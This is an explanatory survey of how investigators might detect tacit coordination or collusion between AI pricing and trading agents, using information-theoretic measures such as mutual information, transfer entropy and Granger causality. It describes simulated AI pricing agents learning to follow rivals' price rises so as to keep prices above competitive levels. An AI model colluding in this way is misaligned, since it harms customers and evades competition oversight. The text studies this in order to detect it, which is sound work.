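# Inferring tacit coordination between AI trading and pricing agents from their action records

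## The inference problem: why AI agents' actions move together

Software now sets many online prices and places a large share of the orders on financial exchanges. Some of this software consists of AI agents, which are programs that use market information to choose actions, such as setting a new price or ordering shares, without a person making each decision. Every agent leaves an action series, the time-ordered record of what it did. The action series of competing agents often move together, and competition authorities, exchanges and economists want to know why.

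One possible reason AI agents' actions move together is tacit coordination, in which agents adjust their actions to one another without messages or an agreement. The form that could harm customers most is tacit collusion, which keeps prices or profits above the competitive level. Information theory provides measures of how strongly two series of actions depend on each other, but these measures don't explain the dependence. Most of the difficulty lies in finding its cause.

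Suppose two shops sell the same coffee machine online, and each uses an AI agent to set its price. At 10:14 one morning, both agents raise the price from $189 to $199. An observer who sees only the prices knows the time and size of the increase, and can check whether the same thing has happened before. The observer doesn't know what the machine costs either shop, what software each shop uses, or what information the two agents received at 10:13.

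### Four explanations for one price rise

The most ordinary explanation is a common driver, something outside both agents that they both respond to. Perhaps the manufacturer raised the wholesale price at 10:13 and each agent passed the increase on. Financial markets produce this pattern constantly. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026), a survey of how trading rules have changed, explains that when a public signal moves the value of an asset, the standing offers of every firm that quotes prices go out of date at once. The firms then race to change their quotes, which move almost together even though none of the firms needs to have looked at another.

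The two agents may also be, in effect, the same agent. Both shops might rent the same pricing service, or one company might own both shops and send them a single instruction. Two copies of a model tend to give the same output when they receive the same inputs, even if neither has access to the other's price. Customers can also have few models to choose from. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration by the US brokerage Robinhood in which the customer could choose from three models made by two developers.

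Alternatively, one agent may have reacted to the other. Shop A might have raised its price because it was running low on stock. Shop B's agent, which checks A's price every few seconds, then found that it could charge $199 without losing customers. This is ordinary competition. A seller that wants only its own profit today will often raise its price when a rival does, for the same reason that it cuts its price when the rival does.

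Under tacit collusion, shop B's agent also follows shop A's price increase, but here it does so because both agents have learned from experience that undercutting sets off a price war and that following is profitable. Simulated pricing agents have learned this in experiments. The price at 10:14 is then higher than it would be if each agent pursued only its next sale.

These accounts differ in whether they involve coupling, which is a causal effect of one agent's actions on another's, whatever its purpose. If someone had frozen shop A's price at $189 at 10:13 and changed nothing else, shop B would still have gone to $199 if a wholesale cost or a shared model explains the rise. If B's agent was competing or colluding with A's, B would probably have kept its old price. Proof of coupling would therefore not prove collusion, because sellers in a competitive market also react to one another. More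 than one explanation can also apply. A pricing service with two rival clients may use each client's price in its advice to the other, in which case the shops have both a shared model and coupling.

### Parallel behaviour, herding, coordination and collusion

*Parallel behaviour* is the broadest term in this area and applies whatever the cause. Airlines that all raise fares in the week jet fuel prices rise are behaving in parallel. *Herding* is narrower. An agent herds when it copies others because it takes their actions as evidence of something it does not know. For example, a trading agent might buy a small mining company's shares only because it sees heavy buying and guesses that the buyers have news. Herding requires coupling but no common aim, and the agents involved may well all lose money.

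Tacit coordination requires agents to adjust to one another. When few people trade a share, buyers and sellers may each wait for the day's closing auction because the other side does. Nobody arranged this, and it can give both sides better prices, so it is coordination without collusion. Two petrol stations on an isolated road collude tacitly if each charges ten cents a litre above the competitive level because it has learned that the other matches any price cut within the hour.

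If the two owners telephone each other and agree to charge the extra ten cents, they have made an *explicit agreement*. Their price boards may look exactly the same as before. Competition law in most countries attaches great weight to the telephone call, but a record of prices doesn't show whether it happened.

### Measuring dependence in bits

Suppose the observer watches the two coffee-machine sellers for 100 hours and records each hour whether each agent raised its price or held it, counting a cut as a hold.

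| Hours | B raises | B holds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A raises | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| A holds | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Entropy is the amount of uncertainty about a variable before anyone looks at it. For outcomes with probabilities p, it is

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. So does shop B's decision here, since B raised its price in half of the hours. An agent that raised in 90 hours out of 100 would have an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because a guess of "raise" would nearly always be right, and an agent that never changed its price would have none.

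Next, tell the observer what A did. In the 50 hours when A raised, B raised in 40, so the chances for B are now 80 to 20, and the entropy of an 80–20 split is 0.72 bits. The hours when A held give the same figure the other way round. Mutual information is the resulting drop in uncertainty:

I(A;B) = H(B) − H(B|A) = 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits,

where H(B|A) is the average uncertainty about B that remains once A is known. An equivalent formula works directly from the cells of the table:

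I(A;B) = Σ p(a,b) log₂ [ p(a,b) / (p(a) p(b)) ].

Mutual information compares how often each pair of actions occurred with how often it would occur if the agents were independent. With the same totals, independent agents would put 25 hours in every cell, so every logarithm and the sum would be zero. In the actual table, the two cells with 40 hours add 0.54 bits and the two cells with 10 hours subtract 0.26, which gives 0.28 bits again.

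Mutual information is zero only if the two variables are independent, so it detects dependence of any shape, including kinds that an ordinary correlation coefficient misses. But it shows neither the direction nor the sign of the dependence. A carries as much information about B as B does about A, and swapping the 40s and the 10s, so that one shop usually holds when the other raises, still gives 0.28 bits.

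Mutual information also does not show why two agents' actions are related. Suppose that in one market, A raises its price at random in half of the hours, and B copies A's move 80 per cent of the time and otherwise does the opposite. In a second market, neither agent sees the other. The wholesale cost rises in half of the hours, and each agent separately follows it about 89 per cent of the time, raising its price when the cost rises and holding it otherwise. Both markets produce the same table of joint actions on average, with 0.28 bits of mutual information, but coupling between the agents accounts for all of the dependence in the first market and none in the second.

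The length of the interval also matters. An hourly table discards the order of events within the hour, which is often what an observer most wants to know. Budish and colleagues (2015), whose work Aldridge reviews, found that correlations between closely related financial instruments hold at human timescales but break down over microseconds. Two agents can therefore look closely linked at longer intervals and unrelated at very short ones.

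### Forks, chains and colliders

Researchers who study causes draw them as arrows, and three small patterns of arrows are common in markets. In a *fork*, one variable drives two others. For example, the wholesale cost affects both shop A and shop B, and a shared model drives two trading accounts.

In a *chain*, one agent influences another through a third. If shop A raises its price, shop B's agent responds to A, and shop C's agent watches only B, the action series of A and C will be statistically dependent although C's agent has never seen A's price. A influences C only through B, so a map with a direct line from A to C would be wrong.

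The dependence between A and B in the fork disappears once the observer accounts for the wholesale cost, and the dependence between A and C in the chain disappears once the observer accounts for B's price. Because both patterns have this property, the observer cannot tell from it alone whether one of the outer variables affects the other, as in the chain, or neither does, as in the fork.

A *collider* is a variable that two others both drive, so the arrows point into it. Suppose two trading agents buy the same share for unrelated reasons, and either agent's purchase is large enough to make the price jump. Their purchases are independent over the whole day, but in the minutes when the price jumped, if one agent was not buying, the other probably was. An investigator who examines only those minutes will see a link created by the selection. Investigators easily make this mistake because an odd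 price is usually what made them look. Controlling for one more variable is therefore not always the cautious choice. It removes a false link if the variable is a common driver, but can create one if the variable is a common effect.

### What records exist and who can see them

Posted prices are the easiest records to get, because anyone can collect them from a shop's website. But these records don't include the seller's costs, its sales, or who or what set the prices. Bids are harder to get. For example, the company that runs an auction for advertising space holds every bid, while a bidder typically knows only its own bids and whether they won.

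Financial exchanges keep more detail than they publish. Their logs can link each order to the firm that sent it, whereas a public feed of trades usually shows prices and quantities without names. Aldridge describes how Aquilina and colleagues (2022) measured races between fast traders on the London Stock Exchange using message-level data, which included the failed orders that ordinary trade data omit. An observer with only the trade data would have seen the winner of each race but none of the losers. Dark pools, which are private trading venues, hide orders until someone reports a trade.

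A broker can also see the instruction behind an order. In May 2026 Robinhood began letting customers connect their own AI agents to dedicated trading accounts. Robinhood (2026) states that customers get a real-time feed of what the agent does, and that its support team can compare what a customer asked for with what the agent did. An instruction such as "sell if oil rises" might be enough to show whether a common driver was at work. The company also states that it does not supervise, monitor or audit these third-party agents, and that data customers share with an AI provider fall under that provider's terms. *睡着觉也能炒股？* (卜), an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports zero-data-retention agreements with the AI laboratories for the agents that Robinhood later built into its own app. Different companies may therefore hold the orders, the instructions and the model's outputs, and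 some of these records may not be kept for long.

### How far deployment has gone

The number of AI agents at work depends heavily on what counts as one. Trading algorithms are old, and Aldridge notes that by the late 2000s high-frequency firms had taken over continuously quoting prices on most venues. Online sellers have also long used repricing software, much of it with fixed rules such as staying a cent below the cheapest rival. Agents built on large language models, which accept instructions in plain English and work out the steps themselves, are much newer. Figures on them are better for trading than for pricing, because shops don't have to disclose what sets their prices.

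Most of those figures come from Robinhood. By early July 2026, its 27.7 million customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for agents, according to The Information, which found that people were largely using the accounts to experiment. Some appeared to use them mainly for research, and some were running different agents against each other to see which did better. At the end of September, Robinhood began offering its built-in agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers. Other firms, including eToro, Public and Coinbase, let customers connect their own agents.

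Roberts reports that over 150,000 Robinhood customers had agentic accounts by late September, with agents "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day. If those were trades, the average account would be making about 200 a day, which is hard to reconcile with experimentation and research. 卜 calls them operations, which could include data requests as well as orders, and that reading seems more plausible. Agentic accounts held more than $250 million of the nearly $400 billion on the platform, only about 0.06 per cent, according to 智通财经's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the company's earnings call of 27 October.

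It is also unclear how autonomous the built-in agents are. Roberts says customers can opt to approve each trade, while 卜 reports that approval is on by default. This matters for inference because, when a person confirms every order, the action series is partly a record of that person's decisions.

Large institutions appear to be further behind, at least by their own account. In *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*, St. Clair (2026) reports that professional traders cite the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships, though these traders have a stake in the outcome. In *Agentic risk management could arrive 'sooner than we think'*, Lipsky (2026) reports that banks' risk departments are held back less by the models than by the platforms and governance needed to run them safely. In *An agentic bank?*, Alexander and Xiao (2026) advise scepticism about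 banks' claims to have adopted AI, because the claims rest on no clear definition.

Research prototypes are plentiful by comparison. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 185 studies, using a search that ran to the end of September 2026. In 80 of them, a system issued tradable actions that the researchers evaluated in a backtest, a simulation, a benchmark or live trading, and 47 of those 80 reported explicit transaction costs. A backtest replays historical prices, which do not respond to the agent's actions. An agent in an ordinary backtest may follow the market closely, but it has no live rival to influence, so a good score there is not evidence of how it would behave alongside another agent.

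## Mutual information rate and transfer entropy, defined and worked through

An agent can react to a rival's move only after the rival makes it, perhaps a second or a day later. The table for the two coffee-machine sellers compares only what the agents did in the same hour, so it would miss any reaction that took longer than an hour. A measure for whole action series has to count dependence at every delay. A map of influence also has to show whose moves came first, which mutual information cannot do.

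A small artificial market is enough to try the measures on. Agents A and B change their prices at regular steps, and A(t) is A's price change at step t. A's changes are white noise, meaning that each one is a fresh random draw, unrelated to any earlier draw. The draws follow a normal (or Gaussian) distribution with a variance of 2. B copies half of A's previous change and adds noise of its own:

B(t) = 0.5 A(t−1) + N(t),

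where N(t) is white noise with a variance of 1.5. B's changes then have a variance of 0.25 × 2 + 1.5 = 2, the same as A's, and on their own they look just as patternless.

At any one step the two changes are independent, because B responds to A's previous change and A's current change is a fresh draw, so their same-time mutual information is 0. But B's change has a correlation of 0.5 with A's change one step earlier. For normal variables with correlation ρ, mutual information is −½ log₂(1 − ρ²), which here is ½ log₂(4/3), or 0.2075 bits. An observer who knew the delay could shift one series by a step and measure all of the dependence. Real delays are seldom known in advance, and a reaction may be spread over several steps.

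### The mutual information rate

The mutual information rate avoids the search for the right delay by comparing entire trajectories. Write Aⁿ for A's first n actions and Bⁿ for B's. The rate is the information that the two trajectories share, divided by their length, in the limit of a very long record:

R(A;B) = lim (n→∞) I(Aⁿ;Bⁿ) / n.

In the copying market, each change by A shares 0.2075 bits with B's next change and no information with B's other changes. A record of n steps contains n − 1 such pairs, because B's first change responds to one that A made before the record began. Ten steps therefore give 1.87 bits, or 0.187 per step, and a hundred steps give 20.5 bits, or 0.205 per step. As n grows, the rate approaches 0.2075 bits per step.

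Same-time mutual information can also be far higher than the rate. Suppose two shops, A and B, alternate daily between $189 and $199 and always match. For an observer who doesn't know which price came first, seeing A's price today reveals B's price today, which is worth one bit. Tomorrow's prices add nothing, because they follow from today's. The two trajectories share one bit in total however long they run, so the rate is zero. *Mutual Information Rate* (Reinhardt, Tjalma and colleagues, 2025) explains more generally that when a series resembles its own past, each further observation adds less new information, so same-time mutual information doesn't measure how much information two series share over time.

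The limit makes sense only if the series are stationary, meaning that their statistical behaviour doesn't change over time. Markets often break this condition. *On the Three Demons in Causality in Finance* (Dong, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reports that the correlation between the daily returns of Pfizer and Boeing shares was fairly weak in 2019, much stronger in 2020 and weak again by 2023. An AI agent that keeps learning, or whose developer replaces the underlying model, can change its behaviour much faster. A rate calculated across such a change averages the relationships before and after it, and may not describe either.

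### Coherence and the Gaussian formula

For stationary Gaussian series, a formula based on *coherence* gives the mutual information rate without using trajectories. An analyst can split any stationary series into regular waves, from slow ones that take months to rise and fall to fast ones that reverse at every step. Coherence at a given frequency is the squared correlation between two series' waves, after allowing for any steady delay between them, and it ranges from 0 to 1. Two agents that both follow the seasons but otherwise set prices independently would have high coherence at slow frequencies and almost none at fast ones.

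In symbols, coherence at frequency ω is

C(ω) = |S_AB(ω)|² / [S_AA(ω) S_BB(ω)],

where S_AA and S_BB are the power spectra, which show how much of each series' variance lies at each frequency, and S_AB is the cross-spectrum, which does the same for their covariance. The rate is then

R(A;B) = −(1/4π) ∫ log₂(1 − C(ω)) dω,

with the integral running from −π to π. Takahashi, Baccalá and Sameshima (2010), in *Information theoretic interpretation of frequency domain connectivity measures*, credit this result to Gelfand and Yaglom, who published it in 1959. Tostevin and ten Wolde (2010), in *Mutual information in time-varying biochemical systems*, read it as a sum over independent channels, one for each frequency. A band of frequencies in which two series move together adds to the rate, and a band in which they don't adds nothing.

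White noise has equal power at every frequency, so both power spectra in the copying market are flat, with a height of 2. The cross-spectrum has a constant size of 0.5 × 2 = 1. Coherence is therefore 1/(2 × 2) = 1/4 at every frequency, and the formula gives ½ log₂(4/3) = 0.2075 bits per step, as before. The one-step delay affects only the phase of the cross-spectrum, which the calculation does not use. Coherence therefore detects a delayed reaction even when the delay is unknown, but it does not show which agent is reacting to the other, because swapping A and B leaves it unchanged.

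Prices and orders are often far from Gaussian. A shop may hold a price for days and then move it by exactly ten dollars. Reinhardt and colleagues tested the Gaussian formula against exact rates computed by simulation, using a system from cell biology that also moves in jumps. In this system, the number of molecules of one kind sets how fast molecules of another kind appear, one at a time. Even with large numbers of molecules, when a Gaussian model describes the fluctuations very well, the formula gave only a lower bound. At one setting it gave 1.67 bits per unit of time, while a formula that keeps the separate events gave 2.58, which matched the simulations. The Gaussian formula does not distinguish the arrival of molecules, which carries information, from their decay, which carries none. Price changes are separate events too, so coherence may well understate how much information two pricing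 agents share, although Reinhardt and colleagues did not test a market-like system.

### Conditional mutual information and transfer entropy

To find a direction, the observer has to compare what A's past adds with what B's own past already shows. The tool for this is *conditional mutual information*, the information that two variables still share once the observer knows a third:

I(A;B|Z) = H(A|Z) − H(A|B,Z).

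The conditional mutual information between A and B given Z is zero only if A and B are independent given Z. In the coffee-machine market where each agent separately followed the wholesale cost, A and B had 0.28 bits of mutual information, but their conditional mutual information given the cost was zero.

Schreiber (2000), in *Measuring Information Transfer*, applied this idea to a series' own history. Write A⁻ and B⁻ for everything the two agents did before step t. The *transfer entropy* from A to B is

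T(A→B) = I(B(t); A⁻ | B⁻) = H(B(t)|B⁻) − H(B(t)|B⁻,A⁻).

This is the amount by which A's past reduces the uncertainty about B's next action, beyond the reduction that B's own past already provides.

Conditioning on the target's own past matters because most series have some memory. Suppose A's price has a correlation of 0.8 with its previous value and depends on nothing earlier, and B posts the price A had one step ago. B's latest price is then the price A had two steps before its next one, so B's latest price and A's next price have a correlation of 0.8² = 0.64. Delayed mutual information from B to A is 0.38 bits, even though A's price doesn't depend on B's. Transfer entropy from B to A is zero, because B's past adds no information about A's next price once A's own past is known.

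Schreiber checked this on a simulated chain of units in which each unit affects only the next. Delayed mutual information was often well above zero in both directions, but transfer entropy against the chain's direction stayed consistent with zero at every coupling strength he tried. At one strength, the units settled into an alternating pattern, much like the two shops that switch prices every day. Mutual information was then one bit and transfer entropy was zero.

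The copying market has no memory, so the calculation is short. B's own past is no help in predicting B's next change, which leaves a variance of 2. Once the observer knows A's previous change, only the variance of N remains, which is 1.5. The entropy of a normal variable falls by half the logarithm of the ratio between the two variances, so

T(A→B) = ½ log₂(2/1.5) = 0.2075 bits.

In the other direction, A's next change is a fresh draw that no record of the past can predict, and T(B→A) = 0.

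Suppose a third agent, C, joins the copying market and copies B just as B copies A, forming a chain. Then C(t) = 0.5 B(t−1) plus noise of variance 1.5. A quarter of A's change reaches C two steps later, and the transfer entropy from A to C is ½ log₂(2/1.875) = 0.047 bits. *Conditional transfer entropy* also conditions on the past of other series. When B's past is included, the value from A to C falls to zero.

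The same step can remove the effect of a common driver, but only if the observer has recorded that driver. In a sleeping patient, Schreiber found more transfer entropy from heart rate to breathing than in reverse, over a wide range of resolutions, but he noted that both signals could be responding to a common external trigger.

### The link with Granger causality

Economists had a similar test long before 2000. The mathematician Norbert Wiener proposed in 1956 that one series causes another if its past improves predictions of the other, and the economist Clive Granger turned the proposal into a working method. A *Granger-causes* B if a forecast of B that uses the pasts of both series has a smaller error than one that uses B's past alone. The usual measure is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two error variances:

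F(A→B) = ln [ error variance without A's past / error variance with A's past ].

Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009) proved in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* that, for Gaussian series, F is exactly twice the transfer entropy when both use natural logarithms. In the copying market, the error variances are 2 and 1.5, so F = ln(4/3) = 0.288. Half of this is 0.144 in natural units, or 0.2075 bits, which matches the market's transfer entropy. Given this equivalence, an analyst with roughly Gaussian data can run two ordinary regressions instead of estimating entropies from a finite record, which is much harder.

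Transfer entropy and Granger causality can differ when the series are not Gaussian. *The relation between Granger causality and directed information theory* (Amblard and Michel, 2012) gives an example in which one series responds to the square of another. A pricing agent would behave this way if it raised its price after any large move by its rival, up or down. The two series have no linear correlation, so a Granger test with linear forecasts detects no influence, but transfer entropy is above zero.

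Neither measure gives the strength of a reaction. Cattafesta, Dawson and Srivastava (2026), in *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy*, studied linear systems in which each value depends only on the step before, and compared transfer entropy with the size of the response itself. Using only the latest value of each series as its past, they obtained

T(A→B) = ½ log₂[1 + F_op (1 − ρ²)],

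where F_op is the variance that A's last move adds to B's next one, relative to B's noise, and ρ is the same-time correlation between the two series. In the copying market F_op is 0.5/1.5 = 1/3 and ρ is zero, which gives 0.2075 bits again. Now suppose B responds to A just as strongly, but A moves slowly and B has tracked it for so long that their prices have a correlation of 0.95. The transfer entropy falls to 0.023 bits, about a ninth of its former value, because B's own last price already reveals nearly everything about A's.

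An investigator would most like to find pricing agents that have learned to match each other closely, but close matching makes transfer entropy small. In recordings of brain activity from ten people, Cattafesta and colleagues found that the Granger measure fell 39 per cent below the size of the response when they conditioned on the receiving region alone, and 73 per cent below it when they conditioned on all the other regions as well. Low transfer entropy between two shops is therefore poor evidence that they ignore each other.

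### Splitting the rate into three parts

Transfer entropy and the mutual information rate fit together in a simple identity. Faes, Mijatovic and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for the Time- and Frequency-Domain Assessment of High-Order Interactions*, start by writing the rate as the uncertainty about each agent's next action given its own past, minus the uncertainty about both next actions given both pasts:

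R(A;B) = H(A(t)|A⁻) + H(B(t)|B⁻) − H(A(t),B(t)|A⁻,B⁻).

Next, take the uncertainty about each action given *both* pasts, and subtract and add it back. The first subtraction turns H(B(t)|B⁻) into the transfer entropy from A to B, and the second turns H(A(t)|A⁻) into the transfer entropy from B to A. What remains is the information that the two next actions share with each other once the observer knows both pasts. The result is

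R(A;B) = T(A→B) + T(B→A) + I(A(t);B(t)|A⁻,B⁻).

The econometrician John Geweke proved this for Gaussian series in 1982, and Amblard and Michel showed that it holds in general. In the copying market, the three parts are 0.2075, 0 and 0.

The last part, the *instantaneous term*, has no direction. It contains all the dependence between actions in the same step that neither agent's past explains. If the coffee-machine sellers both raise their prices at 10:14 and the record is accurate only to the minute, the increases add to this term whether A moved first and B followed twenty seconds later, B moved first, or both responded to a change in the wholesale cost. Amblard and Michel stress that the term measures statistical dependence, which is not equivalent to a causal link.

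Some moves really are simultaneous. Bidders in a sealed-bid auction cannot see one another's current bids, so they cannot react to them within the same round. Any dependence that remains after conditioning on earlier rounds must come from something else, such as a shared cost or a shared model. This makes the instantaneous term quite informative here.

### What coarse time stamps do to the parts

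More often, moves look simultaneous only because the record is too coarse. Dong and colleagues note that share prices change from second to second, while analysts commonly use returns by the minute, hour or day. They show that if each recorded value averages many fast steps, an effect that one variable has on another one fast step later appears immediate.

The copying market shows how quickly this happens. Suppose the observer records only the average change over each block of steps. Most of B's reactions then fall in the same block as A's change, and only A's last change in a block affects B in the next one. The formulas above give these values, in bits per recorded block.

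| Steps in each block | A to B | B to A | Instantaneous term | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2075 | 0 | 0 | 0.2075 |
| 2 | 0.0500 | 0 | 0.0500 | 0.1000 |
| 10 | 0.0023 | 0 | 0.1638 | 0.1661 |
| 60 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.1996 | 0.1997 |

With blocks of two steps, half of the dependence can no longer be assigned a direction. If B reacts after one second and the record has one row per minute, this is true of practically all of the dependence. Averaging also removes shared information, which the last column does not show. A block of 60 steps contains 12.45 bits of shared information before averaging and 0.2 bits afterwards.

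A record of snapshots also fails if the observer notes both agents' changes only at every second step. Each of B's recorded changes then responds to a change by A that isn't in the record, so every measure, including the instantaneous term, is exactly zero. In *Detectability of Granger causality for subsampled continuous-time neurophysiological processes*, Barnett and Seth (2016) analysed snapshots of a smoother system that runs in continuous time. They found that Granger causality decays exponentially once the interval between snapshots exceeds the delay of the reaction. They also found that it becomes very hard to detect at particular intervals, and that at others, sampling less often makes detection easier. An investigator therefore needs to know roughly how fast the agents react before choosing a record.

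For trading agents that react within microseconds, only an exchange's own message logs are likely to record time finely enough. Many published Granger tests assume that the instantaneous term is zero, which Amblard and Michel call unrealistic when the process moves faster than the sampling. An analyst who reports only the two transfer entropies could conclude from one-minute data that two closely linked agents are unrelated. Reporting the instantaneous term as well would at least reveal the dependence.

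### Does transfer entropy measure a flow?

James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2016), in *Information Flows?*, argue that transfer entropy, despite its name, should not be read as the amount of information that flows from A to B. They define such a flow as information now in B whose cause lies solely in A's past. They give examples in which transfer entropy is positive although there is no such flow, and others in which it is zero although A influences B.

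Their example of a missed influence needs three series. In a pricing version, shops A and B each toss a coin every hour to decide whether to raise or hold their prices. Shop C follows an exclusive-or rule, raising its price in the following hour if exactly one of them raised and holding if both did or neither did. A and B together determine C's action. But an observer who compares only A with C sees C raise in half of the hours after A raised and in half of the hours after A held, so A's past doesn't help predict C. The same is true of B. The pairwise transfer entropies from A to C and from B to C are both zero, as is the mutual information between any two of the shops, and a map drawn from pairs would show three unconnected shops.

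Conditioning on the third shop changes the result. Once the observer knows B's action, A's action determines C's next action, so the conditional transfer entropy from A to C is one bit. The conditional transfer entropy from B to C is also one bit, although C's next action has only one bit of uncertainty. Adding the two values or crediting either shop with the whole bit would be a mistake.

A false flow can arise with only two agents, A and B. Suppose B raises its price if exactly one of the two agents raised its price in the previous hour. The transfer entropy from A to B is then one bit, but that information comes from the two agents' pasts combined. A's past alone does not help predict B, and the bit could equally be credited to B's own past, which supplies all of it once the observer knows A's.

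James and colleagues trace both problems to a common misreading of conditional mutual information. Conditioning on B's past removes information that both pasts provide, called *redundant*, but it also adds information that only their combination provides, called *synergistic*. The misreading is to treat conditioning as simply subtracting whatever B's past explains. Transfer entropy is the sum of the synergistic information and the information unique to A's past. Only the unique part would count as a flow, and when they wrote there was no generally accepted way to measure it.

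James and colleagues chose the exclusive-or for its simplicity, but it is an odd way to set prices. A more natural rule has a milder form of the same problem. Suppose C raises its price only when both rivals raised theirs in the previous hour. The pairwise transfer entropy from either rival to C is 0.31 bits, so a pairwise map would include both links. Conditioning on the other rival increases the figure to 0.5 bits. The two rivals together account for 0.81 bits, but the pairwise figures add up to 0.62 and the conditional figures to 1. An agent that has learned to respond to several rivals at once could easily follow a rule of this kind, so the numbers on a pairwise map are unreliable as shares of influence even when the links are right.

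James and colleagues accept transfer entropy as a measure of how much one series reduces uncertainty about another. It is a sound test of prediction because a true value above zero from A to B means that B's next action is statistically dependent on A's past, even given B's own past. A value of zero rules out only this pairwise kind of dependence, as the exclusive-or example shows.

Amblard and Michel connect transfer entropy to ordinary hypothesis testing. The test compares how probable B's observed record is under two models, one that uses A's past and one that doesn't. If the first model is right, the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second grows by the transfer entropy at each step, on average over a long record. In the copying market, a hundred steps would typically give about 20.75 bits, or odds of nearly 1.8 million to one in favour of the model that uses A's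 past. Those odds assume that the observer knows both models exactly, and having to estimate them from the record weakens the evidence. The evidence also concerns only prediction, and it would build up just as fast if B never looked at A's prices and a common driver reached A one step before it reached B.

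## Recovering an interaction network from finite records

In the worked examples so far, the observer knew the exact probabilities. An investigator has only a finite record, and usually has to compare many agents. Suppose 40 shops sell the coffee machine, each with its own pricing agent, and the investigator has 500 hourly observations for each shop, or about three weeks. The investigator first estimates a measure such as the mutual information rate for every pair of shops, then compares each estimate with the values that unrelated shops would produce, adjusting for the number of pairs tested. Pairs whose values are still unusually high after this adjustment are linked in the network. Some of these links will join shops that affect each other only through a third shop, so the investigator finishes by removing them.

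### Why short records overstate dependence

The simplest estimator sorts each series into bins, counts how often each combination of bins occurs, and puts those frequencies into the formula for mutual information. Statisticians call the result a plug-in estimate. For unrelated agents it is too high on average, because some combinations occur more often than others by chance and the formula counts every such difference as information. With k bins for one series, m bins for the other and N independent observations, the excess is about

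(k − 1)(m − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits.

The table for the two coffee-machine sellers had two bins per series and 100 observations, so its excess is about 0.007 bits, which is small compared with 0.28 bits. With ten bins per series and 500 observations, the excess is 81/693, or about 0.12 bits. Two unrelated shops would show this much apparent dependence, which is more than half of the dependence in the copying market.

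Conditioning makes the problem worse because the investigator needs a separate table for every value of the third variable. If that variable also has ten bins, the excess is ten times as large, or about 1.2 bits. Transfer entropy always conditions on the target's own past, so even its simplest version, with one past value of each series, has an excess of this size. Reducing it to 0.01 bits would take about 58,000 observations, or more than six years of hourly prices.

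Using fewer bins reduces the excess, which falls to 0.013 bits with four bins. Antonopoulos (2022), in *Network inference combining mutual information rate and statistical tests*, requires the average number of observations per occupied cell to be at least the number of occupied cells. If every cell is occupied, a four-by-four table needs 256 observations and a five-by-five table needs 625, so 500 hours are enough for four bins but not for five. But with only four bins, a one-dollar price rise and a three-dollar one can fall in the same bin, which makes them indistinguishable.

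With many variables, the plug-in estimate can also be too low. *Identifying Influential and Vulnerable Nodes in Interaction Networks* (Lee, 2024) gives an example in which a sender tosses a coin at every step, and a receiver's next state is the exclusive-or of the sender's state and its own. The true transfer entropy is one bit, and a record of just four transitions, one for each combination of their states, gives exactly that value. Lee then estimates the transfer entropy from the sender to the receiver and an unrelated coin-tosser taken together. In the same four transitions, each joint state of the receiver and the coin-tosser occurs only once, so it seems to determine the next joint state perfectly. The estimate drops to zero because the sender's state adds no further information.

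Lee found the same failure in real data on 879 types of bacteria in one person's saliva, recorded over 226 days. The estimated transfer entropy from each type to all the others together was zero for every type. An investigator who asked which of 40 agents most influences the rest of the market could similarly get zero for every agent. To fix this, Lee first finds the statistically significant links and then measures a node's influence only on the nodes it is linked to. In the exclusive-or simulation, this estimate reached the true value after about ten observations, even with six unrelated series present. In a larger simulation, the estimate for the most influential node stayed at zero for the first 30 or so observations because the search for links had missed the real ones.

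### Nearest-neighbour and Gaussian estimators

A *nearest-neighbour* estimator needs no bins. Antonopoulos lists it among the standard methods and credits it to Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, who published it in 2004. Each observation becomes a point whose two coordinates are the actions of A and B. For every point, the estimator finds the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, where k is a small number such as four. It then counts how many other observations lie within that distance in A's value alone, n_A, and in B's value alone, n_B. If the agents are unrelated, many observations that are close in A are far apart in B, so the counts are large. If the agents depend closely on each other, the counts are small. The estimate, in natural units, is

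I(A;B) = ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_A + 1) + ψ(n_B + 1)],

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to a logarithm for large numbers.

This method has finer resolution where observations are denser, and its bias for unrelated series is usually small. But it assumes that values vary continuously. If a shop always changes its price by exactly ten dollars, many points coincide and the distances between them are zero. Analysts often add a little random noise to separate such points, though for prices like these a table with one bin per price level is probably better.

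A *Gaussian* estimator measures only the correlation and converts it to bits. It estimates one quantity, compared with 81 for the ten-bin table, so its excess at 500 observations is about 0.0014 bits, and conditioning on a third variable barely changes this. It is therefore often the only practical choice when records are short and there are many agents. However, like a linear Granger test, it misses nonlinear responses.

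### Surrogates, trends and memory

Because the excess depends on the estimator and the data, analysts usually measure it with surrogate data. The simplest kind is a *permutation*, made by shuffling the hours in shop B's record. The investigator estimates the mutual information between A and the shuffled series, then repeats this with new shuffles, perhaps a thousand times. The shuffled series have the same bins and length as the real one, so they have a similar excess. The p-value is the share of surrogates whose estimates match or exceed the real one. A small p-value means chance alone would seldom produce so high an estimate.

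Shuffling also destroys the correlation between successive values in a series, which matters because many prices move slowly. Suppose two unrelated prices each have a correlation of 0.95 with their own previous value. 500 hourly values of each price then give only about as much information about the correlation between them as 26 independent observations would. Chance correlations of 0.2 are typical, but the 5 per cent significance threshold calculated from shuffled records is only 0.09. About two-thirds of such unrelated pairs would exceed that threshold.

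Trends can be even more misleading. If two shops raise their prices steadily with inflation, the correlation between their prices will be close to one, and a longer record will make the false link look more certain. Antonopoulos warns that regular oscillations have a similar effect in finite data. Using price changes instead of price levels removes most of a steady trend, but not a daily cycle.

A *time-shift* surrogate keeps almost all of each series' memory. The investigator shifts B's whole record by a random number of hours and moves the part that runs off the end to the beginning, so A's actions line up with the wrong hours of B's. But if the record is short and prices change slowly, few shifts differ much from one another. A trend in B's record also creates a sudden jump where its original end meets its original beginning.

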